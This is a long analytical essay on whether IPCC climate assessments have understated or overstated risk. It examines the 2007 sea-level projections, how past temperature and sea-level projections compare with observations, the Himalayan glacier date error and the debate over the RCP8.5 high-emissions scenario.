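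The delegation wanted a table without any ice-flow term and a sentence explaining that ice flow would add 3 cm at the 1993–2003 rate, but could add 10 cm, 20 cm or more. The printed numbers would have been slightly lower, and readers would have known exactly what they covered. No other delegation supported the proposal. The authors rejected it partly because, they said, they could not recalculate the numbers quickly enough.

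O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the 2007 report gave no projection for West Antarctica. They concluded that new observations were the main cause, as the IPCC authors had said, but that the way the IPCC had organised the work also contributed. According to extracts from the study on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog (Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*), the IPCC had changed both its writing teams and the structure of its report since 2001, which made the uncertainty about West Antarctica harder to handle. None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

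Other IPCC teams had reported disagreement in their published findings. The team assessing climate sensitivity, which measures how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, showed the full spread of estimates with their probabilities. Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and rated its confidence in it. IPCC practice therefore allowed the sea-level authors to publish a wide range without agreeing on how likely the values within it were.

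Michael Oppenheimer had publicly criticised the 2007 report before he co-wrote this study, so its account of the decision comes partly from one side of the dispute. The account is still fairly generous to the IPCC authors, and allows that they may have been right not to force an agreement. O'Reilly's earlier abstract, *Assessing Assessments*, reported that many of the people involved thought leaving out the ice sheets was brave, while others thought it was a serious error. It added that many may have felt little need for an estimate because they did not expect the ice sheets to be a main source of sea level rise this century.

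Curry put much of the blame on the 2001 report. In her view it was overconfident about West Antarctica, and the 2007 report then failed to explain what had changed and why. The sequence of events fits her view well, since the 2001 report dismissed the risk based on arguments that the behavior of glaciers began to contradict a year later.

### The critics and the authors' reply

James Hansen of NASA blamed the low figures on a general "scientific reticence" (Hansen 2007), but Oppenheimer and three co-authors blamed the drive for consensus. *The Limits of Consensus*, their paper in *Science*, argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another consensus (Oppenheimer et al. 2007). They wrote that reports built on consensus draw attention to the expected outcome, and that the numbers for that outcome then become fixed in policymakers' minds.

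The sea-level table was the main example Oppenheimer and his colleagues gave. They noted that the models behind it lacked rapid ice flow and could not fully explain the observed sea level rise. The 2001 summary had included a figure for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica by name. They thought the IPCC could have drawn on past climate records or the judgments of individual experts. In the excerpts printed in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they compared the omission with the one in the ozone models. Most researchers, they wrote, had discounted reactions on particles years before the ozone hole was discovered, and assessments had generally played down the absence of those reactions from the models. On that account, the ozone modelers' omission was also partly a matter of judgment.

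Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. He told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that the IPCC gave its sea level projection in one place and the limits of the models in another, so reporters and officials took the projection for the full story. His example was Bjørn Lomborg, who was then touring the United States arguing that sea level rise was no great problem and citing the IPCC's range. When Peck asked whether climate sceptics would exploit a franker account of the uncertainty, Oppenheimer said that he fully expected it and that the IPCC should not let this paralyse it.

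Solomon and other IPCC authors answered in *Science* in January 2008 with a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk. They pointed to the summary, where they had written that ice flow might increase and that they could not bound the effect. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, their position was that the report had openly stated that there was no consensus on how large the effect could be.

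Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that the authors were treating words as a substitute for numbers. They distinguished between the values in a prominent table and the narrative that qualifies them. They also argued that it made little sense to highlight projections from models that had failed to match the behaviour of the ice sheets.

The authors were right that they hid nothing, since the caveat was in the same summary as the table. But the news coverage of early 2007 supports the critics on how people read the summary. Journalists reported a cut from 88 cm to 59 cm, although the table's heading stated that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. Nobody seems to have tested whether a wider range would have led to better coverage. It might have produced headlines about the top number alone.

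Rahmstorf raised two further problems. First, the models gave an average rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003, while tide gauges showed 1.8 mm. The IPCC authors acknowledged in the chapter that this gap "may imply an underestimate in projections", but Rahmstorf wrote that the Germans tried in vain to get the discrepancy into the summary. Second, the sea-level range left out the extra warming from carbon that land and oceans release as the climate warms, although the temperature range in the neighbouring column included it. The temperatures therefore ran up to 6.4°C, but the sea-level figures covered warming only up to 5.2°C. Rahmstorf estimated that this difference amounted to about 15 cm of sea-level rise.

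Adding 20 cm for ice flow and 15 cm for the carbon feedback to the 59 cm gives 94 cm, before any correction for the models' shortfall. Rahmstorf concluded that nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre. He wrote that planners should consider a much wider range than 18 to 59 cm, but that he was not predicting a higher rise than the IPCC.

### Estimates that did not depend on ice-sheet models

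Rahmstorf had published an alternative estimate in *Science* in January 2007, shortly before the Paris session. He ignored the separate processes and looked at how fast the sea had risen in the past at different global temperatures. Methods of this kind, called semi-empirical, assume that the rate of rise is proportional to how far the temperature stands above some balance point:

rate of sea level rise = a × (T − T₀)

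T₀ is the temperature at which sea level would hold steady, and Rahmstorf estimated both T₀ and the constant a from past records. If the sea rises by 2 mm a year when the world is 0.6°C above T₀, for example, the formula gives 10 mm a year at 3°C above it. The IPCC used the same kind of proportionality in its example of accelerating ice flow, but Rahmstorf applied it to all sea level rise and got a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 m by 2100. Live Science's *Climate Report Called Too Rosy Before it's Released* compared his range with the 5 to 23 inches (13 to 58 cm) in early versions of the IPCC report, so the criticism began before the summary was final.

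The paper came out too late for the IPCC's literature deadline, though according to *Climate change prediction* some findings from this line of research reached the writing team. Horton, Herweijer, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2008), in *Sea level rise projections for current generation CGCMs*, soon applied the approach to newer climate models. A later version of the approach, described by Skeptical Science, projected a rise of 75 to 190 cm by 2100, with melting ice contributing a growing share. RealClimate (2010) listed four assessments and six papers since the IPCC report that all concluded that the rise could exceed a metre. The one notable exception was a 2009 paper by Siddall and colleagues, who withdrew it after RealClimate pointed out numerical errors.

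That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of the six papers were by Rahmstorf, who writes for RealClimate, or used his method. Every paper that uses the method also extends a relationship observed over a small range of temperatures to much larger ones, and ice sheets may not respond to 4°C of warming in proportion to how they responded to less than 1°C. Their response could be much stronger, or it could fade as the glaciers that are easiest to drain run out of ice. Groundwater that farmers pump from wells also eventually reaches the sea, so if pumping caused more of the past rise than scientists had thought, the method attributes too much of that rise to warming and its projections are too high. The *Sea level rise discussion thread* (2012) on Curry's blog raised this objection after new estimates of groundwater loss appeared.

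In September 2008, Tad Pfeffer, Joel Harper and Shad O'Neel published "Kinematic Constraints on 21st Century Sea Level Rise", also in *Science*. They calculated how fast glaciers would have to flow to raise sea level by a given amount by 2100, and asked whether ice could plausibly move that fast. They concluded that a rise of more than 2 m was physically untenable. Even 2 m would require every source to accelerate quickly to an extreme rate, and they considered about 0.8 m more plausible.

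Their paper set an upper limit on sea-level rise, which the IPCC authors had said they could not do, and did so without a working model of the ice sheets. Many journalists reported it as a downward revision. The scientists at RealClimate (2008) complained about this, because most informed upper limits had already been well below 2 m. Pfeffer and his co-authors replied on the blog that the criticism had surprised them.

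The 2 m limit is hard to reconcile with the later semi-empirical projections, whose upper end of 190 cm is just 10 cm lower. Pfeffer's team thought a 2 m rise was possible only if everything accelerated to its limit at once. Either the statistical method overshoots at high temperatures or the physical limit is too strict, and sea-level measurements over the next few decades will not show which. Both lines of work imply that a rise well above 59 cm was physically possible.

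### An omission that the authors disclosed

The 2007 range left out a process its authors knew about, and they disclosed the omission. In their own example, including it would add 10 to 20 cm, raising the top of the range by between a sixth and a third. The direction of the effect was less certain than critics sometimes imply, since the authors thought ice flow might also slow down, but the possible increase was several times larger than the possible decrease.

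Showing that the central estimate was too low is much harder. It hardly differed from the 2001 figure, and the best reason to suspect it is that the models failed to reproduce the sea-level rise since 1961, as the authors reported in the chapter. Nor can anyone show that the range was too narrow for its probability, because the authors refused to state one. Readers who needed a probability to design a sea wall had to assume one, and many would have assumed that a rise above 59 cm was very unlikely.

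The summary was weaker than the chapter because it left out the warning about a possible underestimate and the two rough upper limits for Antarctica. The Germans had asked for the summary to include the warning, so that omission was deliberate, although the record does not show who resisted or why.

Reluctance to cause alarm may have played a part, but the evidence can be explained without it. The authors passed over two options that would have lowered the number. They gave figures for what they could calculate and described the rest in words, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended to IPCC authors three years later.

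The IPCC could have published a better table, because the chapter already contained figures for accelerating ice flow. Other organisations used those figures. *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from GRID-Arendal, an environmental information centre in Norway, shows the model range as a dark bar and the possible extra rise from ice flow as a lighter extension on top. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published tables that add the extra discharge to the 2007 projections, which raises the top of the A1FI range to about 76 cm. The IPCC has included changing ice flow in its main projections since 2013.

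## Past IPCC projections compared with what happened

A single projection, such as the 2007 sea-level table, cannot establish a pattern of understatement. The IPCC has published projections since 1990, so researchers can now compare several with decades of measurements. The first global temperature projection was too high, and later ones have been about right. For sea level, the 1990 projection was also too high, the 1995 one was close, and those of 2001 and 2007 were too low. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the 2007 report's models projected, though the published comparison covers only three summers.

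### Temperature

The First Assessment Report (1990) projected 0.7 to 1.5°C of warming by 2030, according to *IPCC plus 20*, a Maclean's article on a 2012 study by David Frame and Dáithí Stone. If warming were linear, half of that, or 0.35 to 0.75°C, would have occurred in the first 20 years. The measured warming was 0.35 to 0.39°C, which Frame and Stone called "on the borderline". *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers* (dana1981, 2012), a Skeptical Science post, cited the same study as confirmation of the IPCC's models. Both readings are defensible, because the measured warming was just inside the range, at the low end, and the middle of the range was about 50% too high.

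Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, was more critical of the 1990 projection. *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* (Pielke 2008) compared each report's projection with temperatures up to 2007. The 1990 projection was far above the observed temperatures, while those from 1995 and 2001 matched them well. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller, objected that Pielke had misread the 1990 report's supplement and put the projected warming by 2007 at 0.6°C when it should have been much lower. Pielke accepted that the figure might be 0.45°C, and Schmidt agreed that the projection would still be high.

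In 1995 the IPCC cut its best estimate of warming to 2100 by about a third. In a passage that a reader posted under Pielke's analysis, the IPCC attributed the cut to lower expected emissions, a better treatment of the carbon cycle, and the cooling effect of sulphate aerosols, which are fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight. The 1990 scenario had covered only greenhouse gases, so RealClimate (2008) argued that nobody could properly test it against the real world. A scenario gives the warming that would follow from certain emissions, and if emissions take another path, it becomes obsolete without having been wrong. This is a fair defence of the modellers, but it is less help to a planner who prepared for the projected warming when much less occurred.

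Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated errors in model physics from errors in projected forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. The study compared 17 projections published since 1970, including those in the first three IPCC reports, with observations, first on warming over time and then on warming per unit of forcing. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.4°C from 1.0 watt. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model's physics was right, because the projection and the observations both give 0.4°C per watt.

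When projected warming was compared directly with measurements, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four showed too much warming and three too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. The three IPCC projections were consistent in both comparisons, though the 1990 report projected that forcing would rise 55% faster than it did. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. A projection counts as consistent if the 95% range for the difference between model and measurement includes zero. This is a modest standard, because over a short period that range is wide enough for a projection with a large error to pass.

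Climate models simulated more warming than occurred between 1998 and 2012. The period began with an exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so, and warming was slow afterwards. Pielke (2013) compared the trend from 1990 to 2012 with each report's projection, using the warmest of four temperature records, so the others would have shown larger gaps. He also quoted a paper in *Nature Climate Change* that found recent warming "significantly less than that simulated by climate models". The table shows his percentages beside the skill scores that Hausfather and colleagues calculated for the years from each report's publication to 2017. A skill score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score below 0 is worse than assuming no warming.

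| IPCC report | Measured warming as a share of projected, 1990–2012 | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 47% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Second (1995) | 91% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third (2001) | 80% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (2007) | 80% | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are weak evidence on their own. The uncertainty range for the 2001 report's forcing-corrected score runs from −0.13 to 0.98. The 2007 report's projections could be compared with only ten years of data, so Hausfather and his co-authors left them out of their main analysis.

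Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, traced the slow warming to natural causes. La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, had lowered temperatures by about 0.09°C over ten years, and low solar activity by another 0.05°C. Together, these effects nearly cancel the 0.15 to 0.20°C of warming per decade that the 2001 report projected. After they subtracted these effects and those of volcanoes, temperatures followed the IPCC's central projections closely.

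### How the verdict on one projection kept changing

Almost every check of the IPCC's 2001 temperature projection gave a different result. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) found warming of 0.33°C in the 16 years to 2006, in the upper part of the projected range. It gave natural variability as the first possible reason for the high reading, but added that aerosols might have cooled the planet less than expected or that the models might not be sensitive enough to carbon dioxide. Four years later, the Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* showed that a few cool years had lowered the measured trend from 0.22°C a decade to 0.19 or 0.17, depending on the data set, which was near the centre of the range. By 2012 Pielke put warming at 80% of the projection, though he had earlier used the highest-emission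 scenario to represent the 2001 report, which sets a tougher test.

The starting year can affect a comparison as much as the final year. The Potsdam Institute page warns against basing a comparison on the single year 1990, because starting a couple of years earlier or later would give a rather different result. Its comparison instead aligned the projections with a smoothed trend based on 29 years of data.

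The debate has since shifted to whether warming is accelerating. In March 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported that the world had warmed by about 0.35°C a decade since 2015, compared with about 0.2°C a decade between 1970 and 2015. In *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery* (Paddison, 2026), Rahmstorf said theirs was the first study to show a statistically significant acceleration, while Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said there was no evidence of one. Claudie Beaulieu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, was more sympathetic to the finding but said continued monitoring was needed to tell whether the change would last. In October, *Global Warming Has Nearly Doubled in Speed Since 2010, Major Report Finds* (McLendon, 2026) covered another report that found faster warming, with the ecologist William Ripple as one of its lead authors.

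The ten-year window is shorter than the 16-year one that gave a misleading trend in 2007, but Foster and Rahmstorf first removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. The 2012 paper gives some idea of how much this helps. Extending the period from 1990–2006 to 1990–2011 lowered the raw trend by 0.06°C a decade but the adjusted trend by only 0.02°C. The increase Foster and Rahmstorf now report is much larger, at 0.15°C a decade. In Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'*, Zeke Hausfather, who led the study of past models, said the removal is imperfect and may leave some natural variation behind. That variation would have to be large to account for the whole increase, although he may well be right that 0.35°C a decade is less precise than it looks.

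Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that the IPCC understated warming. Foster and Rahmstorf noted that the trend is consistent with climate model projections, according to EdexLive's *Global warming has accelerated since 2015, study finds*. A Hungarian analysis of an annual update to the IPCC's indicators put the current rate of warming near the top of the IPCC's pessimistic scenarios but within what the models had projected, according to 24.hu's *Tarthatatlanná vált a másfél fokos melegedés, egyre rosszabb jövő elé nézünk* (2026). The central estimate may therefore turn out too low even if warming stays within the projected range. The same analysis found a difference in the opposite direction for rainfall, where models and IPCC reports had pointed to a global increase but the newer data show no clear worldwide trend.

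One possible cause of the extra warming is cleaner air. Hausfather pointed to falling emissions of sulphur dioxide, which forms cooling aerosols. The 1990 projection was too high partly because it left aerosols out, and a projection that assumed they would persist could be too low. We could not learn much from either error about whether IPCC authors are reluctant to draw alarming conclusions.

### Sea level

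Sea level is the critics' strongest example. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, while the 2001 report's best estimate was under 2 mm. Rahmstorf and colleagues published this comparison online at the start of February 2007, and several other comparisons followed. In 2009 a group of climate scientists issued the Copenhagen Diagnosis, which updated delegates to that year's UN climate talks on research since the 2007 report. Scoop's *Joint Media Release by the Authors of The Copenhagen Diagnosis, 2009* (2009) gives the Diagnosis's main figures.

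| Comparison with the 2001 report | Period | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmstorf and colleagues, 2007 | 1993–2006 | under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
| Copenhagen Diagnosis, 2009 | 15 years to 2009 | about 3 cm in all (implied) | over 5 cm in all |
| Potsdam Institute update | 1993–2010 | 1.9 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
| Rahmstorf and colleagues, 2012 | 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year |

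These four results amount to one finding, because they compare the same satellite record with the same projection, and each later period contains most of the earlier one. Five centimetres in 15 years is the same rate, 3.3 mm a year. CSIRO's *Observations vs Projections* also shows sea level near the top of the 2001 range, but its source is the 2007 paper.

The gap between projected and observed sea-level rise is probably not a temporary fluctuation. Rahmstorf and colleagues noted in 2012 that the 2007 report had acknowledged a similar shortfall for 1961–2003, and that the rate of rise had followed global temperature over 130 years of records. Dams and groundwater pumping could distort the comparison, but over the previous two decades their effects roughly cancelled, at −0.3 mm a year for dams and +0.3 mm for pumping.

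So the central estimate was too low, but measured sea level ran along the upper limit of the 2001 projections, which included the allowance for land ice that the 2007 report dropped. In 2012, Rahmstorf and his colleagues compared the 2007 projections with the satellite record and found that only the highest ones, near the 95th percentile, matched the measured rate. Those projected a rise of 37 to 60 cm over the century, compared with 17 to 60 cm for the full set. Rahmstorf's team warned against treating the models that matched as reliable, since a model might match the past rise only because it had overestimated past warming.

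Pielke's 2008 letter to *Nature Geoscience* also covered the older projections. He wrote in a comment on RealClimate that the 1990 best estimate had overstated sea level rise and the 2001 projection had understated it. RealClimate faulted him for plotting the projections as single lines without their uncertainty ranges, arguing that a prediction can't be tested against a measurement unless it comes with a margin of error. Pielke answered that including the ranges would not change his conclusion. If he is right, the IPCC went from too high to too low in eleven years, which looks more like overcorrection than a steady bias.

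### Two errors that nearly cancelled

The 1995 report fell between the two and was the most accurate. It projected almost 8 cm of sea-level rise over the next 30 years, and about 9 cm followed, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a release about a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues. But the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the projected contributions from other sources, chiefly expanding seawater and mountain glaciers, must have been about 1 cm too high combined.

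Errors like these keep cancelling only if they grow at the same rate. In an invented example, the ice-sheet error grows with the square of time, because the missing process is speeding up, while the opposite error grows steadily. After 30 years the projection is 2 cm too low on ice and 1 cm too high on the rest, so the total is 1 cm too low. After 90 years the ice error has grown ninefold to 18 cm and the other threefold to 3 cm, so the total is 15 cm too low. No one could have foreseen this from the total for the first 30 years alone.

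The accuracy of the 1995 projected total also depends on which measurement it is compared with. PreventionWeb's *The rate of global sea level rise doubled* gives a rise of 11.1 cm from 1993 to the end of 2023, during which the yearly rate went from about 2.1 to 4.5 mm. If the rate had climbed steadily, the total would be about 10 cm. The projection was about a tenth too low compared with 9 cm, but more than a quarter too low compared with 11 cm, which makes "spot on" a generous description.

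Later sea-level projections have so far held up. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo) tested the Fifth Assessment Report's regional figures against satellite data for 2007–2022. With natural variability filtered out, measurements fell inside the 90% range over 96% of the ocean. This time the projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, which includes melting ice.

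### Arctic sea ice

The best-known figure for sea ice comes from the Copenhagen Diagnosis. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Climate Change Accelerating Beyond Expectations, Say Leading Scientists* reported that the area of summer melt in 2007–2009 was about 40% greater than the average projection in the IPCC's 2007 report. Potsdam Institute's *Emissions cut of 40% below 1990 levels by 2020 needed* described the finding differently, reporting that the remaining ice covered about 40% less area than projected.

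Saying that 40% more ice melted than projected is different from saying that 40% less ice remained. Suppose the models projected that 2 of 10 units of ice would melt, leaving 8. With 40% more melt, 7.2 units would remain. With 40% less ice, only 4.8 would. Either way, the ice retreated faster than the models projected on average, but the size of the error is unclear, and three summers are far too few to separate a trend from a run of bad years. The comparison also uses only the models' average, so it can't be used to judge whether the projected range was wide enough.

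### Why the record says little about the tail

Besides sharing data, all these comparisons have another problem with independence. The 1995 and 2001 projections both started in 1990, so when each report appeared, the IPCC had already seen part of the period that critics later scored. Pielke compared this to predicting today's weather at six in the evening, and suspected that the IPCC had adjusted each new projection to fit recent observations. Rahmstorf and colleagues held that nobody tunes climate models to the latest temperatures and that global sea-level data were not yet available to the modellers. Pielke proposed starting every projection in its year of publication, which would settle the matter for future reports.

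A longer and cleaner record would still mostly test the well-understood parts of the system. The magazine Eos reports that expanding seawater accounted for 43% of the rise in sea level between 1960 and 2023. Antarctica has so far contributed less than either mountain glaciers or Greenland, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal, but it dominates the uncertainty about future rise. If two teams both expected 20 cm of rise by 2050, but one put the chance of an Antarctic collapse beginning after 2070 at 1% and the other at 10%, their projections would score the same for decades.

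Of the components of sea level rise, the 1995 report was most wrong about the ice sheets, the only possible source of a very large rise. Törnqvist's team attributes the error to two processes that scientists knew little about at the time: warm ocean water destabilising Antarctic ice from below, and faster ice flow in Greenland.

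## Where assessments overstated: Himalayan glaciers and high-emission scenarios

The IPCC's best-known overstatement of risk also concerns ice. The Fourth Assessment Report (2007) left any acceleration of ice flow out of its sea-level table, but in the same report Working Group II wrote that the Himalayan glaciers could be gone by 2035.

People who think assessments exaggerate can cite more than the wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers. The 2007 impacts summary focused on the harms of warming and said little about its benefits. For about a decade, many researchers used an extreme emissions scenario and called it "business as usual". Some of the newest climate models simulate faster warming than has been observed. In 2014, an economist who led an IPCC chapter took his name off the summary because he found it alarmist. These cases could share a cause, since alarming results attract press coverage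 and reviewers who worry about the climate may not look hard at claims that support their worry.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk adds a political motive for overstatement. It argues that after the Kyoto Protocol failed, advocates wanted to point to certain, present harm because uncertain future risk had not moved governments. The essay is a polemic, but it is less critical of the IPCC than of climate campaigners. It credits the Sixth Assessment Report with finding no major global shift in hurricanes, droughts or floods. That summary is slightly too categorical, since the IPCC judged it likely that the share of hurricanes reaching the strongest categories had grown.

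### A date from a magazine

In the chapter on Asia, the IPCC rated the chance of the glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as very high, as Hood (2010) reported for the news agency AFP.

The date probably began as a misprint. In 1996 the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov estimated that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed his estimate with the year 2035, according to The Independent. The same article quoted Syed Iqbal Hasnain, a glaciologist and vice-chancellor of Jawaharlal Nehru University, as saying that the Himalayan glaciers would be gone by 2035 if they kept receding at the current rate. *New Scientist* then interviewed Hasnain by email and published the date. The campaign group WWF copied it into a report and credited it to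 a working group of glaciologists. As Countercurrents noted, the group's document contains no such date. The IPCC then cited the WWF report.

Hasnain's later accounts are hard to reconcile. The *New Scientist* writer, quoted by Skeptical Science, reported that Hasnain now called his comment "speculative". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*, Hasnain denied ever giving such a date and said he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier.

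Graham Cogley, a glaciologist at Trent University, traced the claim back to its sources in late 2009 and found other mistakes near it. The Himalayas have about 33,000 square kilometres of glacier, a fifteenth of the area the IPCC gave. A table put the retreat of the Pindari Glacier at 135 metres a year, apparently because someone had divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The correct rate is about 23 metres a year. In a letter to *Science*, Cogley and three colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as in the previous four decades to vanish by 2035.

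The IPCC's published review comments show that reviewers questioned the claim, although MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) reported that it had gone unchallenged. Reviewers for the Japanese government asked what level of certainty the authors meant and suggested that such an important statement might belong in the summary. Hayley Fowler, a hydrologist at Newcastle University, wrote that some large glaciers in the Karakoram seemed to be growing. The authors replied that they could not get the papers she recommended, and they kept the sentence. Georg Kaser, an Innsbruck glaciologist who worked on the Working Group I volume, told Hood that he too had warned of the mistake before publication.

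The IPCC was slow to admit the error. In November 2009 an Indian government paper questioned whether the glaciers were retreating unusually fast, and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The panel announced an investigation on 18 January 2010. Two days later it conceded that the paragraph relied on poorly substantiated estimates and that the IPCC's standards of evidence had not been applied properly.

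The 2014 impacts volume called the 2035 date erroneous. The Conversation's later article *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100* gives that estimate for a future without emission cuts, and a loss of a third to a half with them. The 2007 report correctly warned that the glaciers were in trouble, but its date was too early by at least several generations.

Governments never approved the date, because it appeared in a chapter but not in the summary. The error is awkward for the IPCC because it shows that caution varied between its working groups. For its sea-level projections, Working Group I set aside rough estimates of faster ice flow, partly because the research had not yet passed peer review. In the same year, Working Group II printed a date from a magazine interview.

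### What the 2010 reviews found

The UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC works. *Climate Change Assessments*, the council committee's August 2010 report, judged the process a success overall but did not recheck the science. It recommended a stronger role for review editors, who make sure that authors deal with reviewers' comments, and clearer labelling of sources not published in journals.

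The committee's sharpest criticism was that the Working Group II summary attached "high confidence" to claims with little evidence. Its example was a warning that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The committee also objected that some statements were so vague that they were difficult to refute, which made it easy to declare high confidence in them.

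It recommended that authors state a probability only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence. This would help prevent errors such as the 2035 glacier date, but like the similar rule in the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, it leaves poorly understood tail risks without numbers.

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) checked the regional chapters of the 2007 impacts volume and published *Assessing an IPCC Assessment* in July 2010. Its reviewers found nothing that undermined the main conclusions, but they did find that the IPCC had misread a study and so projected a 50 to 60% fall in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off West Africa. PBL itself caused another error by telling the IPCC that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26%, and rivers could flood another 29%.

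PBL also found that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects and left out benefits that the chapters described. Governments had agreed to this focus on risk, but the authors had not explained it clearly. People planning for danger need a list of harms, but a reader who took it for a balanced forecast would have been too pessimistic.

The errors about the glacier date, the anchovies and the Dutch lowlands all overstated the danger. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all three would overstate it one time in eight, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. It is weaker still because critics that year were looking for exaggerations.

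### A worst case read as a forecast

RCP8.5, the most disputed of the climate modellers' emission scenarios, dates from 2011 and is named for the extra heating it assumes by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by 2100. SSP5-8.5 replaced it in the Sixth Assessment Report.

The creators of RCP8.5 meant it as a very high emissions path, at the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy, and attached no likelihood to it, according to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. But many scientists and journalists presented it as what would happen without new policies. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Researchers also favoured it because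 strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variability.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued against this usage in a 2020 *Nature* comment, calling the business-as-usual story "misleading". Clean energy had become cheap and coal use had levelled off, so they asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Shortly before, in the Breakthrough Institute's *A 3C World Is Now "Business as Usual"*, Hausfather had argued that existing policies and commitments pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, well below the 4 to 5°C in many baseline scenarios.

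In reply, Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, noted that a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed had already used the argument to dismiss rapid emission cuts, but this objection does not address the argument's accuracy. Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate that he would happily drop the phrase "business as usual", but that doing so was not very substantive. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues used data to argue that total emissions since 2005 had tracked RCP8.5 closely. Hausfather and Peters answered that two mid-range scenarios from the newer set matched near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did.

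In the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC largely sided with the critics. The 2021 physical-science volume called the likelihood of such high emissions low, in light of developments in energy. A box in *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, from the 2022 volume on limiting warming, described high-end scenarios as considerably less likely than before but impossible to rule out. It added that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were useful only for studying high-end risks and did not represent typical business as usual. Yet SSP5-8.5 remained one of the five main scenarios in the 2021 volume, and a reader who looked only at the projections would not have learned how unlikely it was thought to be.

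In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) dropped it from the next round of climate modelling, which will feed the Seventh Assessment Report. They judged emissions that high to "have become implausible", given the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends. The new top scenario, called High, assumes that governments roll back current policies. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) uses one simple climate model to calculate the warming from the highest scenario of each generation.

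| Highest scenario | IPCC reports | Warming by 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2001, 2007 | 4.6 (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2013–14 | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021–23 | 4.6 (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Seventh, in preparation | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |

President Donald Trump announced that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong, but the IPCC did not build the scenarios and RCP8.5 was never a forecast. How much of the fall in projected warming reflects real progress depends on where the world was heading before. Hausfather, Peters and Forster take the average of the no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, as the fairest guess. On that basis, technology and policy account for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the current-policy scenario. The remaining 1°C counts as progress only if the worst case is mistaken for the expected one.

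This overstatement was large and lasted for years, but it concerned the central estimate. In 2011 nobody had shown that a world like RCP8.5 was impossible, and a report on tail risk needs a scenario of that kind. Mislabelling it as the expected outcome made the future look worse than the evidence supported and gave critics a reason to dismiss the scenario altogether.

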